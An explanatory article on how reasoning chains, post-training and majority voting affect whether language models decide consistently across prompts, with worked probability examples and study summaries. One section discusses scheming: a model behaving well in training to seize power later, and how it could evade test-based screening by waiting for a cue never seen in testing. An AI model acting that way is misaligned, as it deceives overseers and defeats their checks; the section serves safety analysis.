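# How chain-of-thought reasoning and post-training affect whether a language model makes the same decision in different contexts

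## What does it mean to decide the same way from different starting points?

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. People now use these models to settle questions that have only a few possible answers, such as whether an expense claim breaks company rules, which of two applicants to interview, or whether a program may delete a file. One model may be asked the same question thousands of times, in prompts that differ in their wording, the order of the options, or what a user said ten messages earlier, and its answers may differ between prompts.

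Two developments could affect whether a language model makes the same decision from different starting points. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and developers give nearly all of them further training that makes their outputs less varied. Reasoning might lead a model to the same conclusion from different starting points, or it might build on a small early difference until the conclusions diverge. The further training might make a model give the same answer however a question is worded, or it might make the answer consistent for each wording but different between wordings.

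### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To choose the next token, the model computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature, a number that the user or developer sets. In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

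Temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3. At T = 0.5 the probability of "Yes" rises to about 0.84, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.60. As T approaches 0, the answer is always "Yes". Experimenters often set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable output, although rounding differences in the hardware can still occasionally change it. A low temperature reduces the randomness of the draw but doesn't change the model's underlying scores, so it doesn't prevent a rewording from changing the answer. If a rewording lowers the T = 1 probability of "Yes" from 0.7 to 0.4, the answer at temperature 0 changes from "Yes" to "No" every time.

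A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the answer depends on the chain as well as on the question. For a prompt x, the probability of an answer a is a sum over all the chains c that the model could write:

p(a | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

Much of the randomness can therefore enter while the model is still writing the chain, long before the answer. Some models write a chain only when the prompt asks for one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning models as models that have learned through reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought before they answer, and that perform better with a larger budget for those chains. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and shifts toward the outputs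 that scored well.

Training has two phases. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, or weights, until it predicts the next token well in a very large collection of text. Post-training is everything that follows, usually in stages. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers to sample prompts. Preference tuning uses judgments of which of two outputs is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one form of preference tuning, developers fit a separate reward model to these judgments and then train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judged pairs without a reward model. Developers of reasoning models typically add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

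As Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, the usual training objectives don't directly reward consistency. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the probability of the sample answer to each prompt, and reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward of an output to each prompt. Both add up scores one prompt at a time, so neither penalizes a model for answering a question one way and its paraphrase another way. Consistency could still emerge if the training data covered enough variants of each question. Pres and colleagues doubt that more data will achieve this, because developers have nearly used up the text they can easily obtain, yet models are still sensitive to wording and to users' opinions.

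### Four ways to change the starting point

The starting context is everything the model receives before it begins to answer, including wording, option order, framing, examples and conversation history. The smallest test of consistency is to send the identical prompt again, so that only the random draws differ. Even this can change the result. Hägele and colleagues reproduce transcripts in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently to a question about disconnection in nearly every sample.

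Paraphrasing and reordering change how a prompt presents a question but not the question itself. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, requiring them to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". Every model ran at temperature 0, so that a changed answer would reflect the wording rather than chance. The consistency rate for each question was the share of paraphrases that received the majority answer. It averaged about 90 or 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was lower for two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B.

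A consistency rate can make a model look more consistent than it is. If four paraphrases out of five get "Yes", the rate is 80%, yet only six of the ten possible pairs of paraphrases agree. A model that says "Yes" to almost everything will also score well. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore also computed Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa between the answers to the original questions and the answers to their paraphrases was 0.64–0.67 for the three steadier models and about 0.31 for the other two, a much wider gap than in the raw rates. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate. For a question about free higher education, one paraphrase asks whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible without financial burden. A person could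 sensibly answer no to the first and yes to the second.

Framing changes how facts are described without changing the facts. For example, a doctor can report that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation or that 10 of 100 die from it. If the recommendation changes with the description, that is a framing effect. The line between framing and paraphrase is blurred. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) added agreement-seeking expressions to yes/no questions, and many models became more likely to answer "Yes". These expressions add no facts, but they hint at the answer the speaker wants. Stating the user's opinion outright is a stronger hint. Researchers study sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, by varying only the stated opinion and measuring how far the answer moves toward it.

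Conversation history is also part of the starting context, because the model itself has no memory of a chat. *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents* (2025), a software developer's blog post, explains that the model maps one block of text to another, while the chat program stores the messages and sends them back with each new request. Unlike wording and framing, history contains the model's own earlier outputs. A chance difference in the first reply changes the input to every later reply, so two conversations that began identically soon become different starting contexts. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a long series of actions with little supervision. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues study how an agent departs from its assigned objective over time, and warn that the shift can be gradual enough to cause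 only subtle changes in behavior.

### Patience without memory

Whether a model makes the same decision on separate occasions matters for scheming, a much-discussed AI risk. *The Seeds of Scheming* (2025) quotes the developer OpenAI's definition of scheming as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) analyzes the case in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power afterwards. Such a model must pass up a great many chances to act and take one only when it would succeed.

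A human conspirator can decide once to wait and remember the decision, but a model that keeps no memory between conversations can be patient only if each instance, starting from its own context, chooses to wait. If each instance independently waits with probability 0.99, the chance that 500 instances all wait is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With a probability of 0.999, the chance is 61%. For a 99% chance that all 500 wait, each would have to wait with a probability of about 0.99998.

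Given the weights and the contexts, separate runs with fresh random draws are independent. The calculation's doubtful assumption is that every run has the same probability of waiting. If the probabilities differ but their average stays the same, all the runs are less likely to wait, because a product of unequal probabilities is smaller than a product of equal ones with the same average. If the model reliably acts in even one kind of context, the wait will end there, however reliably the model waits in others.

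Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, base a testing method on this weakness. An overseer gives an AI system N tests that look exactly like the real task, ensures it remembers none of them, and deploys it only if it behaved well in all N. In deployment, a misaligned system gains R if it behaves badly and loses 1 if it behaves well; if it never reaches deployment, it gets 0. The system cannot tell which occasion it is on or recall what it did before, so its strategy is a single probability p of behaving well, applied independently each time.

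Such a system passes every test with probability p^N, and passes every test and then misbehaves with probability p^N(1 − p). Setting p to 0 guarantees failure at the first test. Setting p to 1 guarantees deployment and also guarantees that the system never does what it was waiting to do. The best choice lies between them, at

p = [N/(N + 1)] · [R/(R + 1)]

which stays below R/(R + 1) however many tests there are. The chance of a spotless record therefore shrinks toward zero as N grows. Take a system that values misbehavior 99 times as much as it dislikes behaving well, and give it 500 tests. The formula puts p at about 0.988 and the chance of passing them all at about 0.24%.

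The result depends on the system being unable to tell a test from real use. Chen and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the system receive clues about which one it is in. With enough tests, screening still works if every clue also appears during testing with at least some minimum probability. If a clue never appeared in testing, screening would fail, because the system could behave perfectly until it saw that clue. This is the most serious objection to the argument from missing memory, because a model might not need patience in the ordinary sense if it has a fixed disposition to behave well until it sees an unmistakable opportunity to misbehave.

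Carlsmith separates two pieces of reasoning. The conclusion that doing well in training is worthwhile is simple, and the model might store it in its weights so that no instance has to work it out again. But the model may have to check on every occasion whether the time to act has come, which is hard when overseers set traps and control what it sees. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that even a deceptive model that recognizes its training with extremely high accuracy would probably make occasional mistakes. These could be too rare for testers to find by trying inputs, which is the same problem as a per-occasion probability of 0.99998. Notes left for later runs can also give an agent memory, so that it no longer has to decide from nothing each time.

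In its February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle avoid any noticeable misconduct for many months after release. It considers this very unlikely for models at or below the frontier of the time, because it would expect intermediate failures to give warning first. It separately considers the possibility that a model adopts a dangerous goal in a narrow subset of interactions and neither pursues nor hides that goal anywhere else. Anthropic calls its case against this context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker, because it depends more on which scenarios the testers happened to try. A model that behaves consistently within each tested scenario could still behave differently in an untested one.

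Inconsistency also makes bad behavior harder to interpret after the fact. *The Seeds of Scheming* suggests that many small slips, in which a model's next step departs from what it just expressed, may add up to behavior that observers later take for strategy. To tell strategy from accumulated slips, researchers need to know how often the behavior recurs, both when they rerun the same prompt and when they change it.

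### Two kinds of agreement, and how to separate them

Within-context agreement is the probability that two independent runs of the same prompt give the same decision. Cross-context agreement is the probability that two runs give the same decision when they start from different contexts that should receive the same answer. Suppose a model chooses between option X and one alternative, and picks X with probability p_A in context A and p_B in context B. Two runs in context A agree with probability p_A² + (1 − p_A)². Two runs, one from each context, agree with probability p_A·p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B). With more than two options, the probability of agreement is still the product of the two runs' probabilities for each option, summed over all options.

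Variance shows where disagreement comes from. Count a choice of X as 1 and any other choice as 0. Within one context the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when the model always chooses alike and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when X and the alternative are equally likely. Now pick a context at random and then a run within it. The total variance of the decision splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) over the contexts + variance of p between the contexts

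The average within contexts measures how much the model's decisions vary on a single prompt, and the spread between contexts measures how much its tendency to make a given decision shifts from one prompt to another.

Suppose a model picks X with probability 0.7 under frame A and 0.4 under frame B. The variances within the frames are 0.21 and 0.24, averaging 0.225. The mean probability is 0.55 and each frame is 0.15 away from it, so the variance between frames is 0.15², or 0.0225. Chance within a frame therefore accounts for 10/11 of the total variance, or about 91%. A run under A and a run under B make the same choice with probability 0.46, which is the sum of the probability that both pick X (0.28) and the probability that neither does (0.18).

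Then something sharpens the model, so that each frame's existing leaning becomes much stronger, and the probabilities move to 0.98 and 0.05.

| | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X under frame A | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Probability of X under frame B | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Within-context variance (average) | 0.225 | 0.034 |
| Between-context variance | 0.0225 | 0.216 |
| Within-context agreement (average) | 0.55 | 0.93 |
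| Cross-context agreement | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Decisions now vary far less across repeated runs of one prompt, but far more between the two frames. An experimenter who tested only frame A would report that the model is very consistent. The total variance has hardly changed, from 0.2475 to about 0.250, but nearly all of it is now between the frames rather than within them.

For two contexts and two options, average within-context agreement exceeds cross-context agreement by exactly (p_A − p_B)². Cross-context agreement can therefore never be higher than average within-context agreement, but it can be far lower. The gap is 0.3², or 0.09, before sharpening and 0.93², or about 0.86, afterwards.

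Sharpening can also bring contexts closer together. If the model had started at 0.7 under one frame and 0.6 under the other, and moved to 0.98 and 0.95, cross-context agreement would have risen from 0.54 to 0.93. The effect depends on whether the contexts lean toward the same option to begin with. When post-training reduces the variety of a model's outputs to a single prompt, a loss known as diversity collapse, the rise in within-context agreement does not show whether the contexts have moved together or apart.

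Rerunning one prompt many times measures only the variance within a context. A paraphrase test at temperature 0, like that of Alhetelah and Ahmad, measures almost only the variance between contexts. On some benchmarks, Hägele and colleagues give each run a new random seed and a new set of worked examples in the prompt. Their error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs, therefore includes both kinds of variance on those benchmarks.

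### Agreement is not correctness

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question scores perfectly on both kinds of agreement. So does one that answers "Yes" to everything. Pres and colleagues, who want developers to train for consistency directly, see the danger and propose to keep the ordinary training objective alongside the new one, precisely to rule out such trivial solutions. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built for controlled study. (Their name for the property is self-consistency, a term that other researchers use for a method of voting over several chains of thought.)

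Some changes of context should change the decision. Pres and colleagues treat consistency as a rule that links a relation between prompts to a relation between answers. Under *invariance*, the answer should stay the same when the prompt changes, as with a paraphrase. Under *equivariance*, a change in the prompt should produce a corresponding change in the answer. For example, a model that accepts a new fact should start rejecting statements that contradict it, and a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether a claim is true should answer "No" when asked whether it is false. A simple count of matching answers would treat "Yes" to both questions as agreement, even though the two answers contradict each other.

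Agreement across contexts therefore means something only after someone has decided which contexts should receive the same answer, and that decision depends on the task. For example, a user's stated preference is relevant to which restaurant a model should recommend, but not to whether a sum is correct.

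## What does majority voting over reasoning chains show?

A common way to get a more accurate answer from a language model is to ask the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method for chains of thought, called self-consistency decoding, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The chains in a vote normally all start from one prompt and differ only through random sampling, so the method's success doesn't show that chains of thought tend to reach the same conclusion from different prompts.

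### From many chains to one answer

The procedure has three steps. The user first gives the model a prompt that makes it reason before answering, usually by including a few worked examples. The software then samples m chains of thought at a temperature above 0, where ordinary *greedy decoding* would take the most likely token at every step and produce a single chain. Finally, the software discards the reasoning, counts the answers and returns the most frequent one:

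â = argmax_a Σ 1(a_i = a), summed over i = 1, …, m

Here a_i is the answer at the end of chain i, and 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. An answer wins if it gets more votes than any other, even if that is not more than half of the votes.

Wang and colleagues give the example of finding the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25.

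Majority voting relies on the hypothesis that correct reasoning chains reach the same answer while faulty ones scatter across different answers. If 40% of chains reach the correct answer and the other 60% divide equally among six wrong ones, a large vote will almost always be right even though most chains are wrong, because each wrong answer gets only about 10%. If the same 60% all reach one wrong answer, a large vote will almost always be wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that errors scatter less when a model's reasoning mode is on.

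Majority voting produced large gains on math problems in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 reasoning chains per question and compared the most common answer with the answer from a single greedily decoded chain. With Google's PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The gains on commonsense questions were smaller, for example from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA.

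Those models predate reasoning models, and voting helps less when a model is nearly always right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a vote over five samples left the scores of the reasoning models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 unchanged on a 77-question LSAT (the American law school admission test), because the models' few errors recurred in all five samples. On 1,037 questions, voting raised GPT-5's score from 97.3% to 99.0%.

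### The most probable answer to one prompt

A later account explains what the vote is measuring. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, treat it as a Monte Carlo estimate, which means an estimate from random samples. The share of votes for an answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt:

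(1/m) Σ 1(a_i = a) → p(a | x) as m → ∞

This is the same p(a | x) that comes from summing over every chain the model could write, so a large vote finds the model's most probable answer to prompt x. Greedy decoding may miss that answer because it picks the most likely token at each step, and the single chain this produces can end at an answer that most other chains don't reach.

As the number of samples grows, the vote shares approach what Li and colleagues call the "true answer distribution", which is how often the model gives each answer. Extra votes make the estimate of this distribution less noisy, but they do not change which answer is most probable, and that answer may be false. The distribution also depends on settings such as temperature. When Li and colleagues raised the temperature, single answers became less accurate, but majority votes over many samples became more accurate, often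 doing best near a temperature of 1.0. With few samples, a lower temperature worked better, because it takes many votes to detect a narrow lead.

A majority vote over reasoning chains estimates p(a | x), the distribution of answers a to a single prompt x. If rewording the prompt changes this distribution, the most probable answer may change too.

### Voting within frames and across them

Recall the model that picks option X with probability 0.7 under frame A and 0.4 under frame B. Take 15 independent runs under one frame and return the majority choice. If each run picks X with probability p, the vote returns X with probability

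Σ C(15, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(15 − k), summed over k = 8, …, 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 15. For p = 0.7 the sum is 0.95, and for p = 0.4 it is 0.21.

| | One run | Vote over 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X under frame A | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Probability of X under frame B | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Within-context agreement (average) | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Cross-context agreement | 0.46 | 0.24 |

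Voting has made each frame's answer more repeatable but has roughly halved how often the two frames agree. It has the same effect as the sharpening described earlier, but without any training. Averaging over runs removes the variance within each context without changing which answer is more likely there. With 101 runs per vote, frame A would return X almost every time and frame B only about 2% of the time.

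Like sharpening, majority voting makes a model's answers converge across frames that favor the same answer. If the model picks that answer with probability 0.7 in one frame and 0.6 in the other, voting over 15 runs would raise cross-context agreement from 0.54 to 0.76. As the number of votes grows, agreement between two frames approaches 1 if the same answer is most likely in both, and 0 if not.

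Pooling the votes avoids the split. Suppose the software picks frame A or B at random for each of the 15 runs and counts all the answers together. Each run then picks X with probability 0.55, and the vote returns X about 65% of the time. Both frames receive the same answer only because the software returns one answer for both, and the model still responds to each frame as it did before. The outcome also depends on the mix of frames. If more than two thirds of the runs use frame B, the average probability of X falls below one half and the pooled vote becomes more likely to return the other answer. A small pool is also not very repeatable, since a second pooled vote of 15 runs would match the first only about 55% of the time.

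Wang and colleagues tested majority voting over reasoning chains sampled from different prompts, using PaLM-540B on GSM8K. Accuracy was 75.4% when the chains came from 40 different sets of worked examples, 73.8% when they came from 40 orderings of the same examples, and 74.4% when they all came from a single prompt. A developer who needs one answer for many wordings could therefore pool chains across those wordings with little loss of accuracy, at least on that benchmark.

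### When the favorite answer is wrong

On hard questions, a model's most probable answer is often wrong, and majority voting then makes the model give that wrong answer more consistently. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question from each of two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, using one fixed prompt template. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

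Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions and predicted in advance that voting would hurt on at least a third of the other 151. The actual rates were 60.3% and 65.6%.

Yet average accuracy over all 198 questions rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. If the correct answer to one question has probability 0.3 and a single wrong answer has 0.5, one sample is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote over 64 samples is rarely right. If the correct answer to another question has probability 0.45 and three wrong answers split the rest equally, the vote is almost always right. The second question gains about twice as much as the first loses, and a few such gains can outweigh many losses. Qwen's largest loss on any question was 47 percentage points, and its largest gain was 66.

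The headline percentages count every loss, however small, so they need careful reading. Llama's single answers were barely more accurate than guessing, which would score 25%, so Qwen provides the stronger evidence. Bahuguna tried to extend the test to three reasoning models but could not get enough finished answers from commercial services at an affordable price.

To limit voting to questions where it helps, Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise takes a 64-sample vote. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost identical to voting every time. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. When at least 75% of samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, no better than the 30.4% on questions where fewer than half the samples agreed.

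Bahuguna has withdrawn an earlier explanation of this failure and offers no new one, but the rule's design may partly explain its flat result. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer, so the rule saves samples but doesn't correct the answer when the most common one is wrong.

Two other signals failed for clearer reasons. The first was the model's average uncertainty per token. Chains averaged about 602 tokens and only one of them was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was. The second was the answer token's margin, which compares the probability of the chosen letter with that of its nearest rival. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer typically gave their own letter odds of at least 780 million to one. Correct samples had somewhat larger margins than incorrect ones across the whole benchmark, but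 Bahuguna found no detectable difference among samples for the same question, so the margin could not show which sample to trust.

Bahuguna infers that the reasoning chain usually determines the decision before the model writes the answer token. On that view, decisions differ between runs because the chains differ, and very little randomness remains by the time the model reaches the answer. The experiment did not measure where in the chain the model made the decision.

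The correct answer sometimes appears among the samples but loses the vote. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples per question from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into 16 groups. They transferred part of the voting weight from groups whose members disagreed to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy on the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark from 40.7% under majority voting to 42.2%. The small gain required no new samples, so the existing ones contained some useful information that majority voting did not use.

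### Comparing votes from different prompts

To test whether voting leads a model to the same answer from different starting contexts, an experimenter has to take a separate vote in each context and compare the winners. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, did this in a small test within a larger audit. In the main audit, 53 participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts for models of the GPT-4.1 family and drew 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

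Agreement among samples predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the highest agreement. On 77% of the GPQA questions, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, but that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Asking the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the accuracy of its GPQA samples by about 7 percentage points, but average agreement stayed near 80%.

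For the separate test, Ding sampled each of 48 GPQA questions 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random reorderings. The majority answer kept the same content across the reorderings for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose the last letter, "D", only about 15 or 16% of the time, although each letter was correct equally often in the original order. Some of the agreement within each order therefore came from the options' positions rather than their content.

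Reordering lowered GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy from 50% to 29% in this test, but with only 48 questions the confidence intervals overlap. Sampling noise is less likely to explain why the majority answer changed. In a rerun on 48 GPQA questions, an average of 82% of GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed within a single order, so a second vote under the same order should usually produce the same answer.

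Ding's main data may contain a similar effect of wording. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the agreement in wrong votes would appear if a model drew each answer independently from fixed probabilities for that question. They estimated these probabilities from other batches of samples for the same question, then simulated new votes. The simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement for five open-weight models under one fixed protocol. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and only 59–78% on AIME.

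Independent runs of one prompt can't agree more than their shared leanings imply, so the shortfall suggests that the leanings differed between batches. It disappeared when Zhang and colleagues allowed for such differences. Ding's participants each wrote their own prompt, so the most common wrong answer may have varied with the wording. The data can't establish this, because Zhang and colleagues compared different models under different protocols, and Ding's participants did not record which model versions they used.

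A comparison of single answers supports the same conclusion. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on problems about which things are in front of or behind others. Answers to an identical prompt agreed 96.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for answers to different presentations of the same problem. Taking a majority vote over more answers per presentation would remove the disagreement caused by chance, but not the disagreement that arises because the most common answer differs between presentations.

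Where questions have one correct answer, accuracy gains from voting do guarantee some agreement between prompts, because two prompts that both lead to the correct answer agree. If two prompts are right on fractions a and b of the questions, both are right on at least a + b − 1 of them. Wang and colleagues tested PaLM-540B on GSM8K with three sets of worked examples. Accuracy was 56.5%, 54.6% and 54.0% before voting, and 74.4%, 72.1% and 70.4% after. For the best and worst prompts, this minimum overlap rose from 10.5% to 44.8%.

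The gap between those two prompts also grew, from 2.5 to 4.0 percentage points, so even after voting they must have given different answers to at least 4% of the questions. The guarantee depends entirely on correct answers, so it doesn't cover a choice such as which of two applicants to interview, where there may be no single correct answer. The software counts votes only after every chain has ended, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that any single chain recovered from a bad start.

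## How can a chain of thought magnify a small initial difference?

Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so if an early sentence happens to favor one option, the model uses it as evidence in the rest of its reasoning. For example, a model reviewing an expense claim might begin one chain of thought with the missing receipt and another with the fact that the amount is within the limit. Both facts are in the claim, but which one the model writes first could change its conclusion. The decision is then path dependent, meaning that it depends on early differences that should not affect it and that later steps do not correct.

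The same feature also allows correction, because a model can reread its own mistake. Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Let me check" and then recompute a result (self-checking) or abandon a line of argument and try another (backtracking).

### What reinforcement and correction predict

Suppose the model from the earlier example, which picks option X with probability 0.7 under frame A and 0.4 under frame B, now reasons in a chain whose first step favors X with those same probabilities. The final gap between the frames then depends on how the rest of the chain uses that step.

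If the model sticks with the option its first step favors, the final probabilities are still 0.7 and 0.4. Chance in the first step decides each run, but the gap between the frames doesn't grow. Suppose instead that the frame influences every step. The model writes 15 separate considerations, each favoring X with the same probability as the first, and chooses the option most of them favor. The arithmetic is the same as for a 15-run vote, and the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.21.

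Now suppose the model checks its position 20 times. At each check, a chain that favors the alternative switches to X with probability c = 0.10, and a chain that favors X switches away with probability d = 0.01. If P₀ is the starting probability of X, then after n checks it is

P_n = c/(c + d) + [P₀ − c/(c + d)] · (1 − c − d)^n

The last factor shrinks with every check, so the starting point matters less and less.

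| How the chain uses its first step | X under frame A | X under frame B | Cross-context agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks with it | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Follows the majority of 15 steps | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Checks it 20 times | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Checking produces agreement here only because it favors X. If c and d were equal, the probability of choosing X would approach 0.5 in both frames, and two runs would agree only half the time, even on the same prompt. Checking should therefore help mainly on questions with one correct answer.

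If early steps reinforce themselves, the decision should be settled early, and later text should rarely change it. But if checking works, the decision should stay open for longer, and the model should recover from an error that someone inserts into its chain of thought.

### Cutting a chain and continuing it many times

Researchers can use resampling to find where in a chain of thought a decision becomes fixed. They cut a finished chain at some point, let the model continue from there many times with fresh random draws, and count the final answers. If nearly all the continuations end in the same answer, the text before the cut has settled the decision. Repeating this at successive points shows how the probability of each answer changes along the chain.

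In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this at every token of chains from GPT-3.5, an older model without reasoning training. They were looking for *forking tokens*, single tokens whose replacement leads to a very different outcome, so at each position they also tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each.

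One question required the model to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara instead. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Other token choices that changed the likely answer had no obvious meaning. In one math problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

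A statistical test found at least one sudden shift of this kind in 63% of chains for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% for the academic questions of the MMLU benchmark, 27% for GSM8K and none for a simple coin-flip puzzle. These figures describe the path the model took. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of generating a whole chain without drawing an alternative token that would greatly change the distribution of answers. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task, and was only 20% even for the coin-flip puzzle.

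With 30 continuations per token, some apparent forks may be noise. *Forking Fast* (2026), which develops a version of the method that needs less compute, warns that sampling noise and real forks are hard to tell apart by eye when there are few samples. With many more samples, the distribution of outcomes stays flat or drifts slowly over long stretches and changes abruptly at a few points.

For reasoning models, whole sentences are a more practical unit of analysis. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, the study compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with the answers from continuations where the model wrote something with a different meaning instead. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work changed the answers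 more than sentences that carried out calculations.

In one chain, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. Over sentences 6 to 12, continuations became steadily less likely to reach 19. In sentence 13, the model wrote that it would convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached 19 jumped. Its two results later disagreed, so it rechecked the calculation and found the mistake.

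If the experimenters had stopped the model at sentence 13 and made it answer immediately, they would have missed this turn, because the model had not yet done the calculation that leads to 19. Forcing an early answer shows what the model would choose based on its reasoning so far, while resampling shows where the reasoning is likely to lead.

We can't infer from the 20 chains how often such turns occur in general, because Bogdan and colleagues studied cases where the outcome was still open. They chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and ignored sentences after the point where over 98% of continuations agreed.

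### Early decisions about harmful requests

Decisions about whether to refuse a request seem to settle much earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 benign prompts. They sampled eight chains per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and generated eight final responses from each cut point. Four classifier models then labeled the responses as refusals or compliance.

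The continuation variance is 4q(1 − q), averaged over the partial chains, where q is the share of responses from one partial chain that are refusals. The factor of 4 makes its maximum 1. After 20% of the chain, the variance was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as more of the chain was kept. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a model that makes the same decision about 95% of the time from a given partial chain. If a coin flip decided each of the eight responses, the variance would average 0.875.

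Ri and colleagues also examined 2,000 chains sentence by sentence. In 15–34% of them, depending on the model, the text switched at least once between favoring refusal and favoring compliance. They sampled 100 final responses from before and after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the decision, and about three quarters occurred when at least 95% of responses already agreed. When a switch did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested.

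The method limits what the early drop in variance can show. Ri and colleagues describe drawing final responses from the shortened chains, which is closer to forcing an early answer than to letting the reasoning continue. Low variance at 20% therefore means that the model would answer consistently if it stopped there, but a later sentence could still change the decision, as sentence 13 did in the binary-digit problem. The comparison before and after each change of stance is stronger evidence, because it directly tests whether later text altered the decision.

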